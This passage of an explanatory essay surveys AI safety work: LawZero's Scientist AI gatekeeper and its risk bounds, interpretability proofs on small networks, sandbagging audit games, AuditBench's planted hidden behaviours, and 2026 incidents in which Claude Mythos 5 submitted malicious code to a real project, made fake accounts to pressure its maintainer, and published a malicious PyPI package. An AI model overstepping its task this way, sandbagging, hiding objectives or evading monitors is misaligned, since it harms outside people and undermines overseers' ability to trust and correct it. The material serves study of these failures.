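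The factory blocks any action with more than a 5% chance of causing overheating. A gatekeeper that averages over the theories calculates 0.6 × 1% + 0.3 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.2%, so it lets the agent switch off the pump. The simplest cautious rule multiplies each theory's posterior by the chance of harm it gives, picks the theory with the largest product, and uses that theory's estimate. The products are 0.006, 0.006 and 0.03, so the rule picks the failing-part theory. Its estimate is 30%, so the gatekeeper blocks the action.

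The average is a sensible best guess, but the true risk may be far above it. Bengio and his colleagues wanted a figure that the true risk is unlikely to exceed. They proved that the simple rule eventually provides one if the observations are independent. However, nobody can tell when that point has been reached, and an agent's observations are not independent, because what it sees depends on what it has done.

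A second rule works without independence. It ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those above it. The gatekeeper then uses the highest chance of harm on the list. At every moment,

*true chance of harm ≤ highest chance of harm on the list*

with probability at least 1 − α/P(T\*), where P(T\*) is the prior of the true theory.

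With α = 0.01, all three theories about the pumps stay on the list. If the failing-part theory is true, its prior was 0.2, so the bound holds with probability at least 1 − 0.01/0.2 = 95%. With α = 0.2, that theory drops off the list because its posterior is only 0.1. The highest remaining estimate is 2%, and the gatekeeper allows the action. The formula then gives 1 − 0.2/0.2 = 0, which is no guarantee.

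The proof resembles the argument about the gambler and the grid. Unlucky data can make the true theory look improbable, but 1 divided by its posterior probability never rises on average. The chance that this number ever grows twentyfold is therefore at most one in 20. So if the true theory's posterior starts at 0.2, it has at most a 5% chance of ever falling below 0.01. While the posterior stays above 0.01, the true theory is on the list, so the highest estimate on the list is at least as high as the true theory's estimate.

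The bound depends on the true theory being among the candidates. If the real danger is a software fault that none of the three theories includes, the 95% does not apply. The gatekeeper also needs the exact posteriors, which a neural network can only approximate.

A large set of theories creates another difficulty. In the 2025 proposal, a theory's prior halves with every extra bit needed to write it down. A true theory that takes 30 bits would have a prior of about one in a billion, and a 95% guarantee would then require α to be about one in 20 billion. With α that low, the list could include very improbable theories, some of which would probably predict disaster from almost any action. A realistic theory of a hospital would take far more than 30 bits, so α would have to be even lower.

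Bengio and colleagues tested both rules on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. The agent prefers levers it expects to pay well, but a payout above a certain limit makes the machine explode and ends the game. Only 1,024 theories about the payouts are possible, few enough for a computer to track them all. With a small α, the second rule allowed few explosions but blocked almost every action, so the agent won little. With α near 1, it rarely blocked anything, and the machine often exploded. At values in between, it performed much like averaging, sometimes a little better and sometimes a little worse. The experiment shows that a strong guarantee can greatly reduce the agent's winnings, and it gives no clear reason to prefer the second rule to averaging in practice.

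Even a gatekeeper that used the true theory allowed many explosions when it accepted a risk of up to 10% per action. A game lasts up to 25 actions, and if each carries a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion during the game is 93%. A gatekeeper that approves thousands of actions therefore needs a limit on the total risk as well as on the risk of each action.

The cautious rule has an advantage when an agent might tamper with the evidence. While the factory's thermometers work, "the factory overheated" and "the thermometers recorded overheating" fit the data equally well as definitions of harm, so more data can't show which is correct. With a small enough α, both stay on the list. If the first definition also counts tampering as harm, the gatekeeper can block the agent's first attempt to disconnect a thermometer.

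### Why training might produce an honest predictor

These bounds are useful only if the network reports its best estimate of the posterior. Bengio thinks ordinary training works against this in two ways. Imitating human writing can teach a model human drives such as self-preservation, and rewarding answers that people approve of can teach it to influence people. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out LawZero's case that a different kind of training would avoid both problems. The paper calls a predictor honest if its answers depend on its data and prior assumptions, and not on the effects those answers would have, so an honest predictor can still be wrong.

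The first change is to the training data. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a claim that global temperatures will rise by at least 1.5°C by 2035. Scientist AI would not learn this as a fact. It would learn that a certain source made the claim on a certain date, and would have to estimate whether the source made it because it is true, because the source was mistaken, or because the source was lying. The network could therefore learn about lying from the writings of liars without learning to lie. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements would count as facts from the start.

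The second change is that training would never consider what happens after the predictor answers. Suppose two versions are equally accurate, but customers spend more after reading one version's forecasts. A company would normally keep the more profitable version. LawZero's rule forbids choosing a version for that reason, or even because its forecasts have safer effects. Developers may add later events to the data for a future version, but only as ordinary records for it to explain.

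A question also has only one correct probability, given the data and the prior. If training succeeds perfectly, the system will give that probability, so, as with Dalrymple's unique answers, it can't choose among answers to serve a hidden goal. But a real network will make errors, and a hidden goal could determine which ones.

The main theorem of the 2026 paper is about these errors. It calls a predictor dangerous if using it, even behind its own guardrail, raises the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount compared with never answering. Imagine sorting all possible predictors into groups with about the same training score. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, when the weights are random, and let C be the most that training can multiply this share. Then:

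*P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R*

Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, Scientist AI guards a mental-health chatbot, and seriously harming 100 healthy users would take 100 wrong approvals per user, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 errors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that the figure is only an illustration and that the theorem does not assume independence.

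But the figure is so small because the estimate assumes that the errors are independent. A single learned habit, such as judging flattery to be harmless, could cause all 10,000 errors. If one predictor in a hundred had this habit, R would be about 1%. The paper acknowledges a similar problem, noting that its estimate can break down if the training score hardly penalises the kind of error that does harm.

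C is just as uncertain. Training finds networks that random weights almost never produce, so it can enormously multiply the share of some kinds of network. Bengio and his colleagues reply that training selects for accuracy, and that nothing in training favours the dangerous predictors among equally accurate ones. This is plausible, but if R were one in a trillion and C were a trillion, the theorem would not rule out getting a dangerous predictor every time. Nobody can calculate either number in practice. Researchers could disprove a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors with similar scores, but an unsuccessful search would not prove the claim. The theorem's proof takes only a few lines, and almost all the dispute is about its two assumptions.

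### Can a system predict well without pursuing anything?

Predicting a grandmaster's next move probably requires searching for good moves, and predicting a fraudster may require working out how to commit the fraud. Scientists also have to decide which experiments to run to improve their predictions. If accurate prediction needs goal-directed search, training for accuracy may create a search process inside the network. That process could come to serve some other goal, and it might answer honestly until a false answer would advance that goal.

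Bengio replies that modelling an agent is different from being one, since a system can work out what a fraudster would do without wanting the money. He would have ordinary software with written rules search databases or run other programs when a question calls for it, and any learned part that chose the searches would be judged only by whether it improved the estimate. A separate generator would suggest the experiments most likely to distinguish between the theories, and people would carry them out.

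A hidden goal would also require extra instructions, and Bengio and colleagues calculate in the 2025 paper that ten extra bits of them make a theory 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times less probable. Because the network has limited computing power, planning a takeover would also leave less of it for making accurate predictions.

However, the calculation applies to theories in the world model, not to the weights of the network that answers the questions. The argument about computing power does apply to the network, but it is weaker than it looks, because a network that predicts people well may already contain most of what it needs to make plans. Using that ability for another purpose might take very little extra computing power.

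Another safeguard would make the reasoning readable. For difficult questions, the system would write out the statements that support its answer, estimate the probability of each and calculate the answer from them. This is better than an ordinary chain of thought, which may have no effect on the answer. But the same network estimates every probability, and nobody can see how. The 2026 paper acknowledges that beliefs the network cannot put into words may stay hidden, and that a goal-seeking process in the weights remains a concern. Its final reply, that such a process would have to make many coordinated errors, returns to C and R.

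MIRI's question about agents therefore applies to the gatekeeper too. Why should its reasoning work as intended in situations nobody has tried? Bengio answers by explaining how training should shape the network. This explanation gives more grounds for trust than a test record, but it falls short of an understanding of the network's reasoning, because it describes what training tends to produce and not what a particular finished network does. To learn that, researchers would have to look inside the network.

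Limiting the predictor's output helps only partly, as Bob objected when Alice cut her boxed AI's output to a few bits. In *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017) propose restricting a question-answering AI to a short list of answers that people believe to be safe. A gatekeeper that can only allow or block an action is similar and has little opportunity to persuade anyone. But it can still do harm by allowing the wrong action, which the agent will then carry out.

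### What LawZero had built by late 2026

LawZero's case rests so far on mathematics and a small simulation. The slot-machine experiment tested the cautious rules with an exact list of theories, not with a large trained network. The 2026 paper specifies what converting the training data must achieve but gives no complete method, and it leaves tests of its main assumptions to future work. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the paper as a formal case that depends on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

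The rest is planned. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero will use to train and evaluate the main components at scale. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported in November that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail for models such as Claude and Gemini. Neither source gives figures for how many harmful actions a trained Scientist AI catches or how many harmless ones it blocks.

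LawZero started with $40 million, far too little to train a model to match the leading ones. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio planned to demonstrate the method on open-source models first and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for a version on the scale of the leading models. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* describes the immediate goal as a tool that can be attached to existing models.

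A successful demonstration might provide little evidence for the safety case. The 2025 paper's short-term plan is to make a guardrail by further training an existing language model. Such a model has already learned by imitating people, which Bengio wants to avoid, whereas the safety case assumes a predictor trained from scratch. If the first products follow the short-term plan, customers will have to judge them like any other monitor, by how often they fail in tests.

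### When the agent and the gatekeeper miss the same danger

Even an honest predictor with no goals can overlook a danger, and the agent may have overlooked it too. The chance that a harmful action gets through is:

*P(agent proposes a harmful action) × P(gatekeeper allows it, given that this agent proposed it)*

A gatekeeper may miss a larger share of an agent's harmful proposals than of the harmful actions in a test. The test may have used harmful actions of every kind, but a well-meaning agent has already rejected the ones it recognised. The harmful actions it still proposes are those whose danger it failed to notice, and a gatekeeper that learned from the same texts may not notice it either. Suppose that one in 100 of the agent's proposals is harmful and that the gatekeeper missed 1% of the harmful actions in the test. At that rate, one proposal in 10,000 would be harmful and get through.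 If the gatekeeper instead misses half of the agent's harmful proposals, the figure is one in 200, and if it misses all of them, the figure is one in 100, the same as with no gatekeeper.

For example, the medical literature might describe two drugs as interchangeable when one is dangerous for children. The hospital's agent replaces one with the other, and the predictor approves. Neither the agent nor the predictor has a hidden goal, and both have reasoned well from the evidence. The cautious rule would help only if some theory on its list treated the drugs differently.

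The 2025 paper compares the search for theories to mapping mountains with only an altimeter. A searcher may never visit the highest peak, and a network may never consider the best theory. Bengio and his colleagues would therefore give the system every theory that human scientists have proposed. This ensures that it does not neglect known ideas, but it may still miss a danger nobody has suggested. The safety theorem does not cover such dangers, because it measures harm by what an ideal reasoner would expect from the available data.

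As with the grid model, a hostile agent could search for the gatekeeper's mistakes, and even an agent without hostile aims may learn to exploit them if its training rewards it for getting actions approved. The 2024 paper lists this as an open problem. Under the later proposal, requests based on extremely improbable assumptions would be rejected, because estimates are least reliable there, and the predictor would reason for longer about suspicious cases. Both measures should make the agent's search harder, but neither can show that no exploitable mistakes remain.

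Bengio and his colleagues also suggest using a second copy of Scientist AI to guard the first. This could stop a person from using the system to design a weapon, because the second copy would judge whether giving the answer is safe, which is a different question from the one the first copy answers. The second copy helps much less with mistakes about the world, since both copies have learned the same things.

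They add that the strongest guarantees may require an agent built from Scientist AI. Such an agent would be less likely to have hidden goals, if the safety case is right, but it would share nearly all of its gatekeeper's blind spots. A gatekeeper with different training and data would catch more honest mistakes, but people would need separate grounds for trusting the agent and the gatekeeper. A company could measure the overlap in blind spots by testing the gatekeeper only on harmful actions that the agent had judged safe, although the test could include only known dangers.

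## Looking inside trained models to audit them

A company deciding whether to release a network needs to know what it does. Interpretability researchers try to find out from the numbers inside the network. They have recovered the mechanisms of very small networks well enough to prove theorems about them, but they recover only fragments of the mechanisms in large language models. In one large comparison, auditors learned more from well-chosen prompts than from a model's internals.

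### From raw numbers to a tested explanation

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token of a text. Researchers can record all of them, but a single number rarely corresponds to anything a person would recognise, so they look for directions, which are weighted combinations of many activations that rise and fall with something meaningful.

The simplest tool for finding a direction is a linear probe. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, trained probes to detect deception. They told a model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest character, added a true or false statement, and recorded the activations a₁, a₂, …, aₙ. A computer then found the weights that best separated the honest cases from the dishonest ones:

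*score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ*

A high score on a new text means that the activations resemble those of the dishonest character.

A probe can find only what somebody thought to look for, but a sparse autoencoder can find features that nobody specified in advance. It is a second network trained to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few features from a very long list. Researchers look at the texts in which a feature appears and guess what it represents. Some newer tools use a language model to describe the activations in ordinary English, though the description may include things that the activations don't contain.

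Finding a feature in a network doesn't show that the network uses it. A direction that separates lies from truths in the examples might track something else, such as negative wording. To test this, researchers delete or strengthen the feature while the model is running and see whether the model's behaviour changes as their explanation predicts.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked with networks small enough to explain almost completely. They trained 151 networks, each from different random weights, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks got 99.92% of all possible lists right.

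The researchers first split the calculation into three routes. One sets how much attention each number gets, one turns the numbers that got attention into an answer, and one carries the last number straight to the output. They found from the weights that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size, and that raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. The network mostly copies whatever got attention. Given 10, 12, 5, 11, it puts about 73% of its attention on the 12, 21% on the 11 and 6% on the 10, so it answers 12.

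This works for nearly every list because 3.4 is greater than 3, so the largest number gets more attention than the other three combined, even if each of them is only 1 smaller. Copying becomes unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only about one list in 8,000 consists entirely of such numbers.

If the explanation is right, the order of the numbers should hardly matter. Gross and colleagues tested this by zeroing out a component of the networks through which order can affect attention. Average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%. People can now explain why this procedure works, much as they can with bubblesort, even though nobody wrote it.

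### Shorter proofs from better explanations

Gross and his colleagues then turned the explanation into a guarantee. For each network they proved a statement of the form

*average accuracy over all lists ≥ b*

The proof has two parts. The first is a general argument that a certain calculation never overestimates the accuracy of any network with this design. The second is the calculation itself, which a computer performs on one network's weights to get b. The calculation takes up nearly all of the proof's length.

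Someone who treats the network as a black box has to run it on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 lists, which takes roughly 140 trillion operations. Knowing the three routes saves almost all of this work. The network blends the numbers it attends to, so if no single competitor can pull the answer away from the largest number, no mixture of them can either. The computer therefore only has to check lists with at most three different values.

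| What the proof uses | Operations (approximate) | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the inside of the network | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| The division into routes | 34 million | 95.3% |
| The full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The full explanation, with a cruder limit on the errors in one route | 2 million | 0.0003% |

These are four of the 102 proof strategies that Gross and colleagues tried. Shorter proofs generally guaranteed less, because a proof must assume the worst about anything it doesn't calculate. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be stronger when a network's weights fitted the explanation more closely. The guaranteed figure therefore also measures how good the explanation is, which is useful because a plausible explanation of a network can easily be wrong.

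The main obstacle is that small errors add up in the proof. When the researchers simplified several parts of the network separately, each simplification was nearly right. But they couldn't explain why the leftover errors don't reinforce each other, so the proof had to assume that they do. The assumed total was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. Deeper networks would make this worse. If each of 50 layers could enlarge an error by 10%, a proof would have to allow for an error 117 times the original, even if the errors cancel out in practice.

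A tester who ran one of these networks on 299 random lists would usually see no mistakes, and could then say with 95% confidence that it is right at least 99% of the time. That takes far fewer operations than running the network on every list. The shorter proofs take even fewer, but they guarantee lower accuracy. A proof's advantage is certainty, since a random sample could happen to miss the network's mistakes. But the proof only guarantees average accuracy, and a network that is right 95% of the time might do serious harm in the other 5%.

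Each network has a single layer and lacks some standard components of real language models. A language model that reads 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, so a proof about it would have to rely almost entirely on explanation. Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) have since continued this line of work. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to judge explanations found by other methods, a more modest goal than certifying a powerful AI.

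### Hiding something for auditors to find

Since nobody can yet explain a whole language model, researchers ask whether partial tools are enough to find a particular problem. They plant the problem themselves so that they can tell whether an audit has succeeded. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic held a blind audit of a model they had trained to pursue a hidden objective. Two of their techniques have become standard: making a chat model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and making it continue plain text. A model that has learned to withhold information when answering as an assistant may reveal it in another role. Neither technique requires access to the model's activations.

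Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, made the exercise harder by including harmless models. They were looking for sandbagging, in which a model does worse on a test than it could and so appears less dangerous than it is. A red team prepared five models, two of which, Cedar and Oak, underperformed on at least one test. A blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging without knowing how the red team had trained them.

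After 160 person-hours with transcripts, prompts and probes, the blue team had classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three harmless models and judged only Cedar, one of the two harmful models, fit for release. After another 80 hours, this time with permission to train the models, it had classified two correctly. Calling every model harmless would have been right for three models but would have missed both harmful ones.

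Access to the activations helped the blue team, but not enough. The deception probes gave Cedar high scores on many tests, and no other model showed such a consistent pattern. But the probes failed on Oak, and they also reacted to harmless habits such as double negatives. The blue team could not tell whether they had detected deception or something else, so it gave them little weight. It relied mainly on transcripts and on whether different prompts improved a model's results, both of which misled it.

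Further training on a single correct answer worked better than any other method the team tried. It revealed Cedar during the game, and later analysis showed that it would also have revealed Oak if the team had had time to try it on the right test. But a model known to be harmless also gained ten percentage points on one set of questions after this training, so a jump in the score does not prove that a model was holding back.

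In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent in place of human auditors, so they could repeat the exercise thousands of times. They used four combinations of training methods to plant each of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret political loyalties, in Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model. The resulting 56 models rarely admitted to their behaviour when asked. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

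The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which used no internal access, raised this to 58.0% by having a helper model write many different openings for the target model to continue as plain text. Tools that read or changed activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. One of these tools, which pushed the activations towards honesty, reduced the agent's overall success rate to 22.3%.

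Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the agent. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool, could not separate the signal from the noise, or failed to turn the evidence into a correct guess. The British auditors had a similar problem when they distrusted a probe that was right about Cedar. In both cases, extracting a signal from the network was easier than interpreting it. Auditor models more capable than Haiku 4.5 may interpret the signals better, but their targets would also be more capable.

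Results on planted problems may not carry over to problems that arise by accident. Taylor and his colleagues point out that a model that underperforms because of its own reasoning might be easier to catch, because the reasoning may appear in its text, or harder, because the model might adapt to the audit.

### A model that gave the right answer and did the wrong thing

An incident at AISI in July 2026 gives strong reasons to doubt that a model's behaviour in tests reliably shows how it would act elsewhere. If it did, auditors might not need internal tools. AISI had asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI ran the tests with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that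 affected real people and organisations. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. No real-world harm followed.

In its reasoning, the model had called the maintainer a simulated character. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested how much this belief mattered. During a long task, a model periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and inserted up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue from each version, with a simulated internet. Separately, they asked it whether continuing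 would harm a real person.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would do harm and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every run. Even when the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. An auditor who only asked questions would have concluded that the model knew the limits. In a sense it did, but this knowledge did not control its actions during the task.

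Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm a real person. The size of this gap between what the models said and did depended on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, including Mythos 5. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that in Anthropic's own replays from one point in the incident, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models.

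The AISI researchers also built 100 new simulated exercises and recorded how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. When a model did not go through with an attack, they checked its written reasoning for the main cause.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason given for not completing an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
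| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same perfect record, but GPT-5.5 seems to have stopped mainly because the attack was difficult, so it might attack more often if attacking were easier or if it were more capable.

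Opus 5.5 has a better reason, but its record is hard to interpret too. Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that the exercise might be a test of its alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend. Anthropic's newer models did so far more often. This matters because the rate that a test measures is a mixture:

*measured rate = q × (rate when the model suspects a test) + (1 − q) × (rate when it does not)*

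Let q be the share of tests in which a model suspects it is being tested. Suppose q is 98%, and the model never attacks in those tests but attacks in half of the rest. The measured attack rate would be 1%, but the rate in real use could be 50% if nothing made the model suspicious. These figures are invented, and the newer models may just be better behaved. Järviniemi and his colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognising the test.

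A test can also overstate how often a model would misbehave. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. It may have attacked because it thought nothing was at stake, in which case the 32% figure overstates how often it would attack a real target. But Mythos 5 had also called its target simulated when it was real, so Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when a model has written that nothing is real.

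### What the activations added

Looking inside a model should be most useful when its words and actions disagree. In September 2026 Anthropic published an investigation of other incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. The most serious also involved Mythos 5. Anthropic had told the model it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its reasoning, the model kept describing the internet as a simulation.

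The investigators first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence. They showed separate copies of the model each piece of information from the incident on its own, and the copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly read the evidence that way in only 1% of its actions.

They then looked for signs that the model's activations encoded the truth while it was writing something else. One tool, the natural language autoencoder, turns activations into a paragraph of English. The model explicitly called the environment simulated in 234 of its actions. For 44 of these (19%), the tool's description indicated that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text did. A second tool measures how closely activations resemble those that usually come before a given word. Where the model was describing a simulation,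 this tool detected words of doubt such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions, against 8.2% in comparable text.

Both results suggest that the model had doubts it did not write down, but Anthropic considers them inconclusive. The autoencoder's descriptions sometimes include made-up details. For the model's later answers, they included phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". These phrases may only describe the text, because the model was writing an argument that the environment was simulated. Similarly, a description that mentions a real payment page might reflect the page's contents rather than the model's conclusion about it. Anthropic says it trusts the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions more, because researchers have more experience interpreting them.

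The clearest evidence came from changing what the model read. When the investigators added signs that the internet was real just before the model committed to the plan, the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still took the next step towards the attack in about 45% of runs, the same as without those signs. The model stopped using its original route only when the investigators added a line stating that the system was live on the public internet, and in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to publish the package. This is the same kind of test as deleting a component of a small network, except that the investigators changed the input, so they could be sure what they had changed.

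A reminder of the rules had a similar weakness. The investigators told the model to touch only the systems named in the task. When this reminder came in the last message before the model acted, the model stopped immediately in 90% of replays. When it came three turns earlier, the model stopped in 40%.

Anthropic's pre-release audits had not warned of misbehaviour this serious. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of being real. Anthropic also found that its new monitors, which read the model's written reasoning, would have missed the incident because that reasoning led them, too, to conclude that the internet was simulated. A tool that reads activations could in principle catch such a case, but a signal in 19% of the relevant actions is a weak basis for an alarm when the tool's output is sometimes fabricated.

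### Yudkowsky's two objections

Better tools would resolve some of these doubts, but Yudkowsky has two objections that would apply even to good tools. One is that a company that finds a harmful plan inside a network learns that it shouldn't use that network, but not how to train one without such a plan.

Anthropic's investigation partly supports him. The company searched its records of past training for the source of the biased reasoning and found no single cause. But it also found that adding more exercises designed to teach good behaviour reduced the bias in a separate evaluation. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful step about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Finding a fault can therefore help a company partly repair it, even if nobody fully understands it. It can also give a company reason to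 hold a model back, though a competitor could still release a similar model without an audit.

In the British sandbagging game, training on one correct answer restored the full performance of both underperforming models, whether or not the blue team had identified them. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this method for now, since it is more reliable than trying to detect sandbagging. But they warn that the problems they planted may be easier to remove than ones that develop on their own. The method also requires a known correct answer, which developers have for a mathematics test but not for a question such as whether a model will stay loyal to its users.

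Yudkowsky also objects that training against a detector favours the thoughts it misses. If a network is penalised whenever a probe detects deception, training can lower the penalty by making the network honest or by making it represent deception in a way the probe misses, and the penalty doesn't distinguish between the two. The same problem arises when developers reward a chain of thought for looking good.

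AuditBench contains a version of this that requires no internal tools. Sheshadri and his colleagues trained their models not to confess to the planted behaviour. The models confessed much less often, but they all still showed the behaviour, and the group with the more effective training was also harder to audit. The researchers wanted to create difficult targets, but a developer who penalised confessions in the hope of removing the behaviour could get the same result.

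Earlier research showed that training can defeat detectors that read activations. The usual response is to keep some detectors out of training and use them only for audits. Taylor and his colleagues assumed this in their game, so they forbade the red team to train against such detectors. Their probes gave mixed results even under these favourable conditions.

Keeping a detector separate also works only if developers don't retrain and test again too often. Suppose that every model a company trains has the same hidden fault, and that its detector misses the fault one time in ten. If the company retrains after each alarm, it will need ten attempts on average to get a clean result, and the model it releases will still have the fault. Repeated attempts are safe with a sound proof checker, but a detector that makes mistakes gives less assurance with every attempt, unless the developers use the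 alarms to find and correct the cause.

MIRI wanted an account of all of a system's advanced computation, and researchers who use these tools now claim much less than that. Taylor and his colleagues say that ten models and a single blue team, including a practice round, are too few to estimate how often their methods would succeed. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace worst-case proofs with estimates that hold in typical cases. Anthropic wants several layers of protection, including isolated test environments and live monitors, because it cannot yet rely on finding the most worrying behaviour before release.

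An audit that misses some hidden aims can still provide useful assurance. Suppose that one model in ten has a hidden aim, and that an audit detects it 58% of the time, like the best tool in AuditBench, and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance that the model has a hidden aim falls from 10% to about 4.5%. Repeating the audit with the same tools would lower that chance further only if they detected some of the hidden aims they had missed before.
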